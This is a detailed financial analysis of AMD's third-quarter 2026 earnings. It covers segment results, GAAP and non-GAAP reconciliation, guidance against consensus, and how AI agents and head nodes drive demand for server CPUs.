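# AMD's third-quarter 2026 results and its $17 billion fourth-quarter forecast

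## How AMD reports its business and what it had forecast

On November 3, 2026, after US stock markets had closed, the American chip designer Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) reported record revenue of $13.4 billion for its third quarter, the three months to September 26, and forecast about $17 billion for the fourth. It was already November 4 in Asia, and press coverage carries both dates. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) appeared that evening in the United States. 凤凰网's Chinese report, *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026), is dated November 4, Beijing time, and *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y* (Blackwood, 2026) followed the next day.

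### What AMD sells

AMD designs processors and pays other companies, mainly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), to manufacture them. After buying the server builder ZT Systems in 2025, it kept to this model by selling ZT's manufacturing business to Sanmina before it reported that year's third-quarter results (AMD, 2025).

The arrangement means AMD doesn't have to pay for chip factories, but it can sell only what its suppliers deliver. Singh and Agarwal (2026), in *AMD falls as investors demand bigger AI payoff*, cited J.P. Morgan analysts who saw a risk of tight supply through 2027 for TSMC's N3 production process and its CoWoS service, which packages processor and memory chips closely together. In May, when AMD (2026) reported its first quarter, Lisa Su, its chair and chief executive, had said she expected server growth to speed up as AMD expanded supply to meet demand.

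AMD reports revenue and operating income for three segments, defined in a footnote to its second-quarter release (AMD, 2026). Data Center covers EPYC server processors, Instinct AI accelerators, and networking and programmable chips for data centers. Client and Gaming covers Ryzen processors for desktop and notebook PCs, Radeon graphics chips, and "semi-custom" chips, which AMD designs to order for a single customer, mainly for game consoles. Embedded covers processors and programmable chips that go inside other equipment, such as network gear, test instruments and industrial machines.

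AMD divides its segments by product line, not by buyer. Some large cloud companies use AMD's embedded processors to run networking functions in their data centers, and Su discussed that business under Embedded on the August earnings call, according to the transcript in Statementdog's *超微半導體 (AMD) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. The Data Center segment is therefore a close but inexact measure of what AMD earns from data centers.

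AMD reports costs that it does not charge to any segment under "All Other". These are mainly employee stock pay and the write-down of technology acquired through takeovers. In the second quarter of 2026, the three segments earned a combined $3,071 million. Subtracting $1,081 million for All Other left company operating income of $1,990 million.

Within Client and Gaming, AMD publishes separate revenue for PC chips and gaming chips, but only one profit figure for both. Within Data Center, it publishes a single revenue figure that does not separate server processors from AI accelerators. Its managers give growth rates on earnings calls. For the second quarter of 2026, Su said that server sales to both cloud and enterprise customers had grown by more than 70%, and that data center AI revenue had more than doubled. These rates narrow the possible sizes of the two businesses but are not enough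 to calculate them, so every split in dollars is an estimate or a bound.

### Processors and accelerators in a data center

A central processing unit (CPU) has a limited number of cores, each of which quickly runs long, branching sequences of instructions. Operating systems, databases, websites and most business software run on CPUs. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Engineers first developed GPUs to draw images, but the design also suits neural networks, which mostly multiply large tables of numbers.

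AI accelerators are chips designed to do most of the computing in training, when developers adjust a model's internal numbers using large amounts of data, and in inference, when the finished model answers requests. AMD's Instinct accelerators are GPUs.

Accelerators need a host CPU to prepare data, send them work and handle storage and network traffic. AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task in many steps, also add to demand for CPUs. Between calls to the model, an agent may search a database or run code, and those steps usually run on CPUs. On the August call, Su said server CPUs are used as hosts for accelerators, in servers for agents, and in ordinary cloud and business computing. Spending on AI can therefore raise sales of both accelerators and CPUs, and it is not possible to tell from a jump in Data Center revenue alone which product caused it.

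### The accounting terms

The second quarter of 2026, which ended on June 27, supplies an example for each of the terms that AMD and its analysts use.

Year-over-year growth compares a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. Revenue of $11,536 million was up 50% from $7,685 million in the second quarter of 2025. Sequential growth compares a quarter with the one before it, and by that measure revenue rose 13%, from $10,253 million. The year-over-year comparison removes seasonal swings, which matter for PCs and consoles, but it depends heavily on what happened a year earlier.

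Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products. AMD's adjusted gross margin was 56% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 43% a year earlier. Most of that 13-point rise was due to an $800 million charge, mostly on inventory, that had lowered the 2025 margin. AMD took the charge because US export controls restricted sales to China of the MI308, one of its accelerators. AMD said the 2025 margin would have been about 54% without the charge.

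Operating margin is the share left after running expenses as well, such as research, marketing and administration. On the adjusted figures it was 27%.

"Adjusted" here means non-GAAP. GAAP, short for generally accepted accounting principles, is the set of US rules that AMD's official accounts must follow. By those rules operating income was $1,990 million. To reach the non-GAAP figure AMD added back four items:

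- $503 million of stock pay
- $544 million for the write-down of acquired technology and other intangible assets
- $40 million of acquisition-related and other costs
- $17 million for legal matters

The result was $3,094 million, more than 50% higher. The adjustments can also lower a figure. For example, AMD's non-GAAP net income for the quarter excludes a $483 million gain on long-term investments that its GAAP net income includes.

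AMD says its non-GAAP figures make quarters easier to compare because they exclude items that do not reflect the core business. That argument is fair for investment gains and one-off legal costs, but weaker for stock pay, which recurs every quarter and gives employees a share of the company that other shareholders would otherwise hold. Analysts still work mostly with the non-GAAP figures, and AMD forecasts its gross margin only on a non-GAAP basis.

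In May AMD issued guidance, meaning its own published forecast, of $11.2 billion in second-quarter revenue, plus or minus $300 million. The consensus for that quarter was $11.28 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD more than doubles its data center revenue* (2026). Consensus is the average of the forecasts published by analysts, mostly at banks and brokers. It can differ slightly between the data firms that compile it, because they use different sets of analysts.

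### The four preceding quarters

The following figures for the year before the November report come from AMD's releases. The share in the last column is calculated from the two revenue figures.

| Quarter | Total revenue ($ million) | Data Center revenue ($ million) | Non-GAAP gross margin | Data Center share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 9,246 | 4,341 | 54% | 47% |
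| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 10,270 | 5,380 | 57% | 52% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 10,253 | 5,775 | 55% | 56% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11,536 | 6,718 | 56% | 58% |

Data Center accounted for all of AMD's growth between the first and last rows. Its revenue rose by $2,377 million, while total revenue rose by $2,290 million. Revenue from the rest of the company fell by $87 million because a decline in gaming outweighed gains in PC and embedded chips.

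AMD (2026) explained in February that its 57% margin at the end of 2025 reflected the reversal of about $360 million of earlier charges on the MI308 and about $390 million in sales of these chips to China. Without these two effects, the margin would have been about 55%. The underlying margin therefore rose slowly, from 54% to 56%, rather than peaking and then declining.

AMD also exceeded its own guidance in each of the last three quarters of the table, and each time revenue came in above the top of the range as well as the midpoint:

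- For the fourth quarter of 2025 it had forecast $9.6 billion and reported $10.27 billion.
- For the first quarter of 2026 it had forecast $9.8 billion and reported $10.25 billion.
- For the second quarter it had forecast $11.2 billion and reported $11.54 billion.

The first of these beats owed much to the Chinese sales, which AMD had left out of its forecast. Without them, revenue would have been about $9.88 billion, just inside the forecast range. Even so, an investor who had followed the company for a year had reason to treat the midpoint of its guidance as close to a minimum.

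### The August forecast and the fall in the shares

When AMD reported its second-quarter results on August 4, 2026, it forecast third-quarter revenue of about $13 billion, plus or minus $300 million. The midpoint implied growth of about 41% from a year earlier and about 13% from the second quarter. AMD expected a non-GAAP gross margin of about 56%, the same as in the second quarter.

On the call that day, Su also forecast that server processor revenue would grow by more than 80% year over year in the second half of 2026. That figure covers the third and fourth quarters combined. For 2027, she expected server revenue to grow by more than 70% and total Data Center revenue to more than double. AMD planned to start shipping Helios, its rack-sized AI system, late in the third quarter and increase volumes in the fourth, which left little time for Helios to add to third-quarter revenue.

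The $13 billion midpoint was well above the consensus of $12.52 billion, which Singh and Agarwal took from the data firm LSEG. But the shares fell on August 5, and at one point were down 6.6% at $482.53, a loss of close to $59 billion in market value. The drop roughly erased a gain of more than 7% during trading on August 4, before the results came out.

Many shareholders judged AMD against their own expectations rather than consensus, which is the average of analysts' published forecasts. Funds that buy shares (the "buy side") seldom publish theirs. Pedone's *3 reasons AMD's stock is falling* cites Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon's view that these investors had raised their hopes after strong July results from Intel, AMD's main rival in server processors. Some published forecasts for the third quarter were also far above the average, at more than $14 billion according to SiliconANGLE. Second-quarter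 revenue had beaten consensus by only about 2%, which looked small against such hopes. Sebastien Naji of William Blair thought investors would wait for clearer signs that Helios was selling well.

Margins were another disappointment. Harlan Sur of J.P. Morgan said the 56% guidance was modestly below what buy-side investors had told the bank they expected. Dave Vellante of theCUBE Research, a sister division of SiliconANGLE, attributed the pressure on margins to Helios, a complex product that uses large amounts of scarce high-bandwidth memory. AMD's spending on buildings and equipment rose to $808 million in the quarter, from $282 million a year earlier. Andrew Rocco of Zacks Investment Research thought this had probably contributed to the fall, but advised against reading much into it, because AMD had to spend more to launch new products and secure memory.

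Elon Musk had also decided to build SpaceX's computing infrastructure exclusively with chips from Nvidia, the market leader in AI accelerators, and Nvidia's shares rose on the day that AMD's fell. Nobody can separate the effect of that decision from that of the results, but high expectations are still the best-supported explanation for the fall. Analysts at Bernstein, William Blair and TD Cowen all pointed to them, and AMD's share price had more than doubled since the start of the year. Sharma (2026) recorded in *AMD postQ* that, in the days after the report, analysts raised their estimates of AMD's revenue and earnings for both the third quarter and the full year.

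## Revenue, margins and profit in the third quarter

AMD's third-quarter revenue was $13,377 million, 45% more than a year earlier and 16% more than in the second quarter. The quarter ran from June 28 to September 26, according to IT之家's *AMD 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 61.08 亿美元，同比增长 116.29%* (2026).

### Results against guidance and consensus

Third-quarter revenue exceeded the $13.3 billion top of AMD's forecast range, the fifth quarter in a row that revenue has come in above the range. The gap between forecast and result has narrowed since the end of 2025. Revenue was 7.0% above the midpoint in the fourth quarter of 2025, when AMD had left Chinese accelerator sales out of its forecast, then 4.6% above in the first quarter of 2026, 3.0% in the second and 2.9% in the third.

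Analysts had raised their forecasts since August. The consensus figures below come from 财经网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元* (2026), and the cost guidance from S&P Global (2026).

| Measure | AMD's guidance | Consensus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about $13.0 billion | $13.08 billion | $13.38 billion |
| Data Center revenue | – | $8.2 billion | $8.55 billion |
| Non-GAAP gross margin | about 56% | – | 56% |
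| Non-GAAP operating expenses | about $3.65 billion | – | about $3.55 billion (derived) |
| Non-GAAP earnings per share | – | $1.97 | $2.09 |

Essentially all of AMD's revenue beat came from Data Center. Total revenue exceeded consensus by about $300 million and Data Center revenue exceeded its consensus by about $350 million, so revenue from the rest of the company was slightly below analysts' expectations. The Data Center consensus is rounded to the nearest $100 million, so that shortfall could be anywhere from zero to about $100 million.

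Earnings per share beat consensus by more, about 6%, partly because of lower spending. The operating expenses in the table can be calculated from the gross margin, which rose 1.9 percentage points over the year, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026). In the third quarter of 2025, AMD's non-GAAP gross profit was $4,992 million, or 54.0% of revenue. Adding 1.9 points gives a margin of 55.9%, or about $7,475 million of gross profit on third-quarter 2026 revenue. Operating income was $3,923 million, so AMD spent about $3,550 million on research, marketing and administration.

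AMD spent about $100 million less than it had forecast. If analysts had used AMD's cost forecast in their models, the lower spending explains about 5 of the 12 cents by which earnings per share beat their estimates, after tax at AMD's forecast rate of 13%. Higher revenue explains most of the rest.

The gross margin reported in November matched the 56% guidance that some investors had found disappointing in August.

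### From revenue to operating income

The table compares the adjusted income statement with the one from a year earlier. The 2026 figures for gross profit and operating expenses are those derived above.

| Non-GAAP, $ million | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 9,246 | 13,377 | 45% |
| Gross profit | 4,992 | about 7,475 | 50% |
| Operating expenses | 2,754 | about 3,550 | 29% |
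| Operating income | 2,238 | 3,923 | 75% |
| Net income | 1,965 | 3,471 | 77% |

AMD's operating income grew faster than revenue mainly because operating expenses grew more slowly, falling from 29.8% of revenue to about 26.6%. This effect is called operating leverage. A chip designer pays its engineers and software developers however many processors it sells, so those costs take up a smaller share of revenue when sales rise quickly.

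If both margins had stayed the same, operating income would have grown in line with revenue, to about $3,240 million. Actual operating income was about $685 million higher. The better gross margin accounts for about $255 million of that difference, and the slower growth of operating expenses for the other $430 million.

Jean Hu, AMD's chief financial officer, also attributed the quarter's earnings growth to operating leverage, in remarks that Blackwood quotes. The arithmetic supports her, though more than a third of the extra profit came from a higher gross margin. The margin may have improved partly because Data Center and Embedded grew while Client and Gaming shrank. AMD does not publish gross margin by segment, so the effect of this shift cannot be separated from better margins on individual products.

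The same pattern appears in the official accounts, where the growth rates are higher. Pawar (2026), in *AMD Q3 2026 Earnings*, set the two versions side by side:

| Measure | GAAP | Change on the year | Non-GAAP | Change on the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | 54% | +2 points | 56% | +2 points |
| Operating income | $2,832 million | +123% | $3,923 million | +75% |
| Operating margin | 21% | +7 points | 29% | +5 points |
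| Net income | $2,428 million | +95% | $3,471 million | +77% |
| Diluted earnings per share | $1.46 | +95% | $2.09 | +74% |

GAAP operating income grew by 123% because it started from a low base of about $1,270 million and because the costs excluded from the non-GAAP measure grew more slowly than revenue. These costs, mainly stock pay and the write-down of acquired technology, rose by about 13%, from about $970 million a year earlier to $1,091 million, while revenue rose by 45%. The write-down follows a schedule set when AMD buys a company, so higher sales do not increase it.

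Operating expenses also grew slowly from the second quarter to the third, rising an estimated 3% to 6% while revenue rose 16%. AMD reported GAAP operating expenses of $4,213 million for the second quarter. The third-quarter figure, estimated from the rounded GAAP gross margin, was between about $4,325 million and $4,460 million.

Adjusted earnings per share grew 74%, slightly less than the 77% growth in adjusted net income, because AMD had more shares. Dividing adjusted net income by adjusted earnings per share gives about 1.66 billion diluted shares, a count that includes shares AMD may have to issue, for example to employees. That is between 1% and 2% more than a year earlier.

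### Two figures for net income

AMD's third-quarter net income was $2,428 million under GAAP and $3.47 billion on a non-GAAP basis. Some press reports give the non-GAAP figure without labeling it. dpa-AFX's *Advanced Micro Devices Inc. Announces Advance In Q3 Profit* (2026) used the GAAP figure, and 凤凰网 gave both with labels. The distinction matters most when comparing results with analysts' forecasts. Analysts expected adjusted earnings of $1.97 per share, so setting that against GAAP earnings of $1.46 per share would wrongly suggest that AMD missed by a wide margin.

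The following bridge reconciles the two net income figures. The operating line is the difference between the two operating incomes, and the last adjustment is the remainder needed to reach the second net income figure.

| Step | $ million |
|---|---|
| GAAP net income | 2,428 |
| Add back operating items: stock pay, write-down of acquired technology, acquisition costs and others | +1,091 |
| Add back the change in the fair value of customer warrants | +1,097 |
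| Investment gains, tax effects and other items, net (remainder) | −1,145 |
| Non-GAAP net income | 3,471 |

The first adjustment is almost the same size as in the second quarter. The warrant line is a noncash charge of $1,097 million, which reflects a rise in the estimated value of the rights to buy AMD shares that the company has granted to customers. AMD must have recorded it below operating income, because the operating items total only $1,091 million, and stock pay and write-downs normally account for nearly all of that.

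The remainder is the least certain line, and it is larger than either of the others. GAAP net income included over $1.1 billion of net benefits that the adjusted figure leaves out. Part of this is tax, because adding costs back to profit also raises the tax on that profit, but tax alone does not explain it. Assuming AMD's 13% tax rate, its adjusted profit before tax was about $3,990 million, of which about $67 million came from interest and similar income. Adding this $67 million to GAAP operating income and subtracting the warrant charge leaves about $1,800 million, which is less than AMD's reported net income even before tax. Other gains and tax benefits must therefore have contributed more than $600 million. The most likely source is gains on long-term investments, which also lifted net income in the second quarter.

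The two earnings-per-share figures differ by 63 cents, and the warrant charge was 66 cents a share before tax. These amounts are close by coincidence, because the other operating items and the remainder were both large and almost cancelled each other.

These items also distort comparisons between quarters. GAAP operating income rose by 42% from the second quarter to the third, but GAAP net income rose by only 6%, from the $2,297 million that AMD (2026) reported in August. Investment gains helped push net income above operating income in the second quarter, and the warrant charge pulled it back below in the third. Adjusted net income, which excludes the gains and the charge, rose by 26%.

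GAAP net income for the first nine months of 2026 was $6,108 million, up 116% from a year earlier, IT之家 reported. That compares with 95% growth in the third quarter alone, but the export-control charge lowered net income in the same nine months of 2025, which makes the growth look stronger.

Blackwood advises analysts to use the two sets of figures together. Operating income is the better guide to how the chip business did in the quarter under either set of rules, because the warrants and investment gains do not affect it. Net income still shows the profit that belongs to shareholders, and the warrants may eventually cost them something even though the company has paid out no cash.

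### What each segment contributed

| Segment | Revenue ($ million) | Growth on the year | Operating income ($ million) | Growth on the year | Operating margin | Margin a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center | 8,546 | +97% | 2,882 | +168% | 34% | 25% |
| Client and Gaming | 3,722 | −8% | 573 | −34% | 15% | 21% |
| Embedded | 1,109 | +29% | 453 | +60% | 41% | 33% |
| All segments | 13,377 | +45% | 3,908 | +76% | 29% | 24% |

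AMD's segments had a combined operating income of $3,908 million. AMD reports a further $1,076 million of costs under All Other, almost the same as in the second quarter, and subtracting them gives GAAP operating income of $2,832 million.

AMD's revenue rose $4,131 million from a year earlier. Data Center revenue grew by $4,205 million, or 102% of the net increase. Client and Gaming revenue fell by $326 million because a drop in gaming chip revenue outweighed a small rise in PC chip revenue. Embedded revenue grew by $252 million, offsetting about three-quarters of the Client and Gaming decline.

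Data Center accounted for an even larger share of the revenue growth from the second quarter, contributing $1,828 million of the $1,841 million increase. The other two segments together added $13 million. Data Center's quarter-over-quarter growth rose from 7% in the first quarter of 2026 to 16% in the second and 27% in the third. Both server processors and AI accelerators had record sales.

Data Center brought in 64% of AMD's third-quarter revenue and 74% of its segments' combined operating income. A year earlier, its share of that income was 48%. Client and Gaming's share fell from 39% to 15%, partly because Data Center's profit grew so much and partly because Client and Gaming earned $294 million less. AMD now has much less to fall back on if data center spending slows, although its PC and console businesses, which have their own cycles, were never a steady source of income.

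### Why Data Center's margin rose

Data Center's operating income rose from $1,074 million to $2,882 million over the year, and its operating margin rose by nine points to 34%. The segment's total costs, including the cost of making the chips, rose 73%, from $3,267 million to $5,664 million, while revenue rose 97%. The segment kept 43 cents of each additional dollar of sales as operating income, compared with 25 cents on the average dollar a year earlier.

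Part of the improvement is a recovery from a weak year. The margin fell to 25% in the third quarter of 2025, from 29% a year earlier, because AMD spent more on research and development, according to VectorShift's *2025 q3 summary*. Revenue grew by 22%, not enough to absorb the extra spending. Revenue from newer products has since caught up with the cost of developing them. The margin is now about five points above its 2024 level, which is a good result but a smaller gain than the one-year figure.

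The company-wide figures support the same explanation. AMD's adjusted operating margin rose by about five percentage points over the year, roughly three because operating expenses grew more slowly than revenue and two because gross margin rose. Data Center probably followed a similar pattern, since its revenue grew fastest and research is a large fixed cost there. The contribution from the segment's own gross margin is unknown. The mix of server processors and accelerators could have raised or lowered it, and AMD does not publish profit figures for either product group.

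The segment's margin continued to rise in 2026, from 31% in the second quarter to 34% in the third, as the segment again kept about 43 cents of each additional dollar of revenue as profit. Whether it can keep doing so depends largely on the Helios racks. AMD began shipping the MI455X, the accelerator inside Helios, in volume only during the third quarter, so most of the revenue behind the 34% margin probably came from other products. That margin is therefore weak evidence of what AMD will earn on complete racks.

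### Embedded

Embedded is AMD's smallest segment and has the highest operating margin. Its third-quarter revenue was $1,109 million, up 29% from $857 million a year earlier. Operating income rose 60%, from $283 million to $453 million, and operating margin rose from 33% to 41%. The segment accounted for 8% of AMD's revenue and 12% of the combined segment profit.

东方财富网 reported strong demand from makers of aerospace, automotive, communications and industrial equipment, and several consecutive quarters of accelerating growth. The latest quarter fits that description, with Embedded revenue up about 13% from the second quarter and operating income up 17%. These increases are measured against second-quarter revenue of roughly $980 million and operating income of $386 million, as implied by AMD's totals for that quarter.

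Embedded had stronger operating leverage than Data Center. Its revenue rose by $252 million over the year while its costs rose by only $82 million, so about two-thirds of the additional revenue became operating income. The $170 million increase in profit offset more than half of the decline in Client and Gaming.

AMD expects its Embedded segment's design wins to exceed $18 billion in 2026. A company records a design win when a customer chooses one of its chips for a product still in development. The dollar value is an estimate of the revenue the chip will bring in over the product's life, which can be many years for aircraft or factory equipment. At the third quarter's rate, the segment would take about four years to bring in $18 billion.

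Design wins are weaker evidence of future sales than orders. Customers can delay or cancel a product, or sell fewer units than they planned, and AMD receives nothing until it ships chips. The figure still suggests that engineers are choosing AMD's parts for the next generation of equipment, which would support sales after the current recovery in demand ends. The design wins will have little effect on results in the fourth quarter of 2026, because most of the products will not yet be in production.

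## Server processors

AMD's server processor revenue more than doubled from a year earlier in the third quarter. On the November 3 earnings call, Su said that sales to cloud companies and to enterprises that run their own servers had each more than doubled, Kovar reported. In August she had forecast growth of more than 80% for the second half of the year.

According to Futurum Group's *AMD Q2 FY 2026*, the second quarter was the fifth in a row with record server processor revenue. Revenue set another record in the third quarter, the sixth in a row.

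### What the growth rate implies for accelerators

AMD's server processor revenue more than doubled, though the company gave no dollar figure. Revenue for the whole Data Center segment grew 97%, from $4,341 million to $8,546 million, which was $136 million short of doubling. The rest of the segment, which is mainly AI accelerators, must therefore have grown less than 97% and missed doubling by more than $136 million, regardless of the size of the server business a year ago.

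How much more slowly the rest of the segment grew depends on the size of the server business a year ago and how far above 100% server growth was, neither of which is known. The table shows the growth of the rest of the segment for several assumed values.

| Assumed server revenue, third quarter of 2025 | Rest of segment if servers grew 100% | If servers grew 110% | If servers grew 120% |
|---|---|---|---|
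| $2.2 billion | +94% | +83% | +73% |
| $2.6 billion | +92% | +77% | +62% |
| $3.0 billion | +90% | +67% | +45% |

The lowest starting value comes from AMD's outlook. In its summary of the guidance, 东方财富网 reports that data center AI revenue will pass server processor revenue in the fourth quarter, so servers were still the larger business in the third. If the segment sold only these two product lines, servers brought in more than half of its revenue, or above $4,273 million, roughly twice $2.2 billion. The other two values are illustrations.

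The calculation assumes that cloud and enterprise customers together account for all server sales and AMD classified its products the same way in both years. The Venice processors inside Helios racks could make the classification unclear, but AMD had only begun shipping those racks by September.

The conclusion is less certain for accelerators alone, because the segment also sells networking and programmable chips. If those products had brought in $100 million a year earlier and had not grown, and server sales had only just doubled, accelerator sales could have grown 97%, the same as the segment. With server growth of 110%, the other products would have needed to be several times larger for accelerators to match the segment. Accelerator sales probably grew more slowly than server sales, but the published figures are not enough to prove it.

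In the second quarter, accelerators had grown faster than server processors. AMD reported that Data Center revenue had more than doubled, while Su put server growth at more than 70%. A likely reason for the change is that AMD was between accelerator generations, although accelerator revenue still set a record. Chinese sales in the year-earlier quarter do not explain it, since AMD had no revenue from MI308 shipments to China in the third quarter of 2025.

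### Why AI agents need CPUs

Su said that agents contributed significantly to the growth in server sales. A simple chatbot exchange needs little CPU time, because a server only has to pass the question to the model and return the answer. An agent goes through a longer cycle many times. For example, an agent that is fixing a fault in a piece of software might work like this:

1. A control program, running on a CPU, collects the instructions and the relevant files and sends them to the model.
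2. The model, running on accelerators, replies with a next step, such as a command to run the software's tests.
3. The control program checks that the agent has permission and starts the command in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that keeps mistakes away from other systems.
4. The tests run on a CPU. In other tasks the agent might open web pages in a browser or query a company database, which is also CPU work.
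5. The control program adds the results to the text it sends to the model, and the cycle starts again.

A long task can take dozens of these cycles, and slow CPU work delays every one of them.

Each agent usually needs its own sandbox, which uses memory and often some processor capacity even while the agent is waiting for the model. Operators measure processor capacity in threads, the separate streams of instructions that a processor can handle at the same time. A cloud company that assigns two threads to each of 100,000 active sandboxes would need 200,000 threads. Agents also send more requests to the other servers that run the databases and websites they query.

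Large models still run mostly on accelerators such as GPUs, but the steps an agent takes between model calls run much more efficiently on CPUs. Wheatley (2026), in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*, makes this efficiency claim about agents as a whole. In the call transcript that 东方财富网 published, Su said that agents add to demand for both kinds of chip.

Su cited two personal agents, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, as evidence of adoption. She said more than 10 million people had activated Muse in its first six weeks, and that companies were using agents in software development, supply chains and IT operations. She did not say what share of server revenue came from any of these uses.

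### Head nodes

AI also raises demand for the CPUs in head nodes, the host computers that control accelerators. When a model is answering requests, the head node's CPU turns incoming text into numbers and groups the requests into batches for the accelerators. If the CPU falls behind, the accelerators, which cost far more, sit idle.

Demand for head nodes depends on how many accelerators customers install, while demand for processors to run agents depends on how much work the agents do between model calls. Companies hosting agents want as many cores as possible in each processor, but head nodes benefit more from fast individual cores. AMD claims a lead in both.

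AMD can sell head-node processors to customers that use another company's accelerators or their own. OpenAI, for instance, chose Turin as the host CPU for its first custom accelerator platforms. Those accelerators may do work that Instinct chips could have done, but AMD still earns revenue from the host CPUs.

The head-node contracts probably contributed little to the third quarter's growth. Su said that during the quarter AMD had won major deployments with several of the largest model developers and cloud providers, which would build up over the coming quarters.

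### AMD's share of the server market

Most market share figures cover only x86 processors, the type that AMD and Intel make. *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market* (Lilly, 2026) gives Mercury Research's third-quarter figure, and *Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined* (Peddie, 2026) gives Jon Peddie Research's. *AMD reaches 46% of server x86 CPU revenue*, from Tom's Hardware, gives Mercury's estimate of revenue share for the first quarter of 2026.

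| What the share measures | Quarter | AMD's share | Research firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Third quarter of 2026 | 35.5% | Mercury |
| Units | Third quarter of 2026 | 34.1% | Jon Peddie |
| Units | Second quarter of 2026 | 34.5% | Mercury |
| Revenue | First quarter of 2026 | 46.2% | Mercury |

AMD's share of server processor revenue is higher than its share of units because its processors sell for more on average than Intel's. In the first quarter, AMD had 33.2% of units and 46.2% of revenue, which implies about 70% more revenue per processor than Intel.

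Part of that difference arises because Mercury's server processor total includes chips for networking and storage equipment (Lilly, 2026, *AMD Hits Record x86 Market Share To Cut Into Intel's Chip Lead*). Counting only EPYC and Xeon SP, Intel's main data center line, Mercury president Dean McCarron calculated that AMD had 46.4% of units in the second quarter. That figure is almost identical to the first-quarter revenue share, but it is a share of units.

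The x86 figures also leave out servers with Arm processors, a rival type that several cloud companies design for themselves. Arm server shipments nearly doubled in the first quarter, according to TweakTown's *AMD hits an all-time high x86 CPU market share record*. TweakTown's *AMD EPYC dominates the server market with a record 46.2% revenue share* puts AMD at only 27.4% of server units in the same quarter, apparently because that count includes Arm. If so, Arm had about 17% of the whole server market. AMD is gaining on Intel while x86 servers as a group lose some share to Arm.

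### Testing AMD's explanation

Intel's results confirm that demand for server processors was strong across the industry. Revenue in its Data Center and AI segment rose 78% to $7.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). Growth in the second quarter was 59%, according to Martin's *Intel's CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low* (2026). AMD said it gained revenue share in the third quarter, which is consistent with its server growth of more than 100%, compared with Intel's 78%.

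Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said he was "disappointed" that the company had been unable to meet demand (Martin, 2026, *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand*). Intel had already moved production capacity from other processors to server chips the year before, according to Techzine's *AMD gains ground in servers thanks to AI boom*. Part of AMD's gain may come from customers who bought EPYC because they could not get enough Xeons.

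AMD was short of supply too. Its managers acknowledged on the call that demand was greater than supply, according to 东方财富网's summary. Wheatley writes that AMD had no supply problems, but the Su quote he uses is about components AMD has secured for future growth.

Shortages usually let sellers raise prices, so higher prices may explain at least some of the revenue growth. Unit figures help to test this explanation. Peddie estimates that server processor shipments reached 8.13 million in the third quarter, up 23% from 6.59 million a year earlier. Mercury puts the growth at 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025*.

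AMD's 34.1% share of Peddie's total comes to about 2.8 million processors. By Mercury's figures, AMD's share was about 27% in the second quarter of 2025. If its share was similar in the third quarter of 2025, AMD sold about 1.8 million processors that quarter, and its unit sales have since grown by roughly 55%, or by 60% using Mercury's higher share for the latest quarter.

Because revenue more than doubled, average revenue per processor must have risen by about 25% or more. This estimate combines data from two firms, but only large errors would change the conclusion. Volume alone could explain a doubling of revenue only if AMD's share a year earlier had been as low as 21% or 22%.

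The increase could reflect higher prices for the same chips, or customers moving to larger and more expensive ones. Peddie reports a shift to higher-value products and links it to agents. AMD's gross margin also suggests that higher prices were not the whole cause. If AMD had sold $4.3 billion of server processors after raising their prices by 25%, about $860 million of that revenue would have come from the price increase, with no extra production cost. That would have added about three percentage points to the company's gross margin, which rose by 1.9 points. Rising costs or a larger share of low-margin products could have hidden some of the effect, so substantial price rises are still possible.

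The gap between volume growth and revenue growth was wider at Intel. Its server units rose by only about 12% on the same estimates, while segment revenue rose 78%. Intel's segment includes other products, which may explain some of the difference. But Intel's company-wide gross margin also rose, from 38.2% to 43%, which is consistent with higher prices, a shift toward more profitable products, or both.

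The evidence that agents in particular caused the growth is weaker. AMD and Intel both benefit if investors believe it, and Su also credited cloud companies' internal services and ordinary enterprise computing. The Muse figure supports only a small effect. If all 10 million agents ran at once and used two threads each, they would need 20 million threads, or about 156,000 processors with 64 cores and 128 threads each. That is less than 6% of the processors AMD shipped in the quarter, and in practice far fewer agents would be active at the same time. Agents can explain much of the growth only if businesses use them heavily, if each one needs much more computing than this, or if cloud companies are buying well ahead of demand.

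Su has predicted that data centers may move toward one CPU for every GPU, according to TweakTown. But Peddie found that the number of GPUs per CPU had increased in cloud inference, even as data centers kept adding CPUs. CPU sales can grow quickly while that ratio rises, as long as GPU sales grow faster.

AMD expects the server processor market to reach about $220 billion a year by 2030. Its own server revenue in the third quarter was at least about $4.3 billion. If its revenue share was still near 46%, Intel's $7.3 billion would imply about $6.3 billion for AMD, but that is probably too high because Intel's total includes other products. The two companies together were therefore selling roughly $46 billion to $54 billion at an annual rate. AMD's forecast is four to five times that, although it may also include Arm processors.

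### Turin, Venice and Helion

Turin, the fifth EPYC generation, probably brought in much of the quarter's server revenue, since Venice had only begun to ship. Su said that public clouds now use Turin more widely than any other EPYC generation, and that the largest providers offer over 540 instance types based on it. An instance type is a kind of virtual server that customers can rent, with a set number of cores and amount of memory.

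The number of instance types is a poor guide to sales because a provider may run one type on a few hundred servers and another on many thousands. Futurum Group reported that Turin already powered nearly a third of more than 1,600 EPYC instance types in the second quarter, or a little over 500. The count therefore barely changed in the third quarter, when server revenue set another record.

AMD reported record enterprise sell-through, meaning sales to the final customers rather than to server makers and distributors, so the growth is less likely to have come from partners building up stock. AMD also added dozens of first-time EPYC customers, including large companies in financial services, communications, retail and healthcare.

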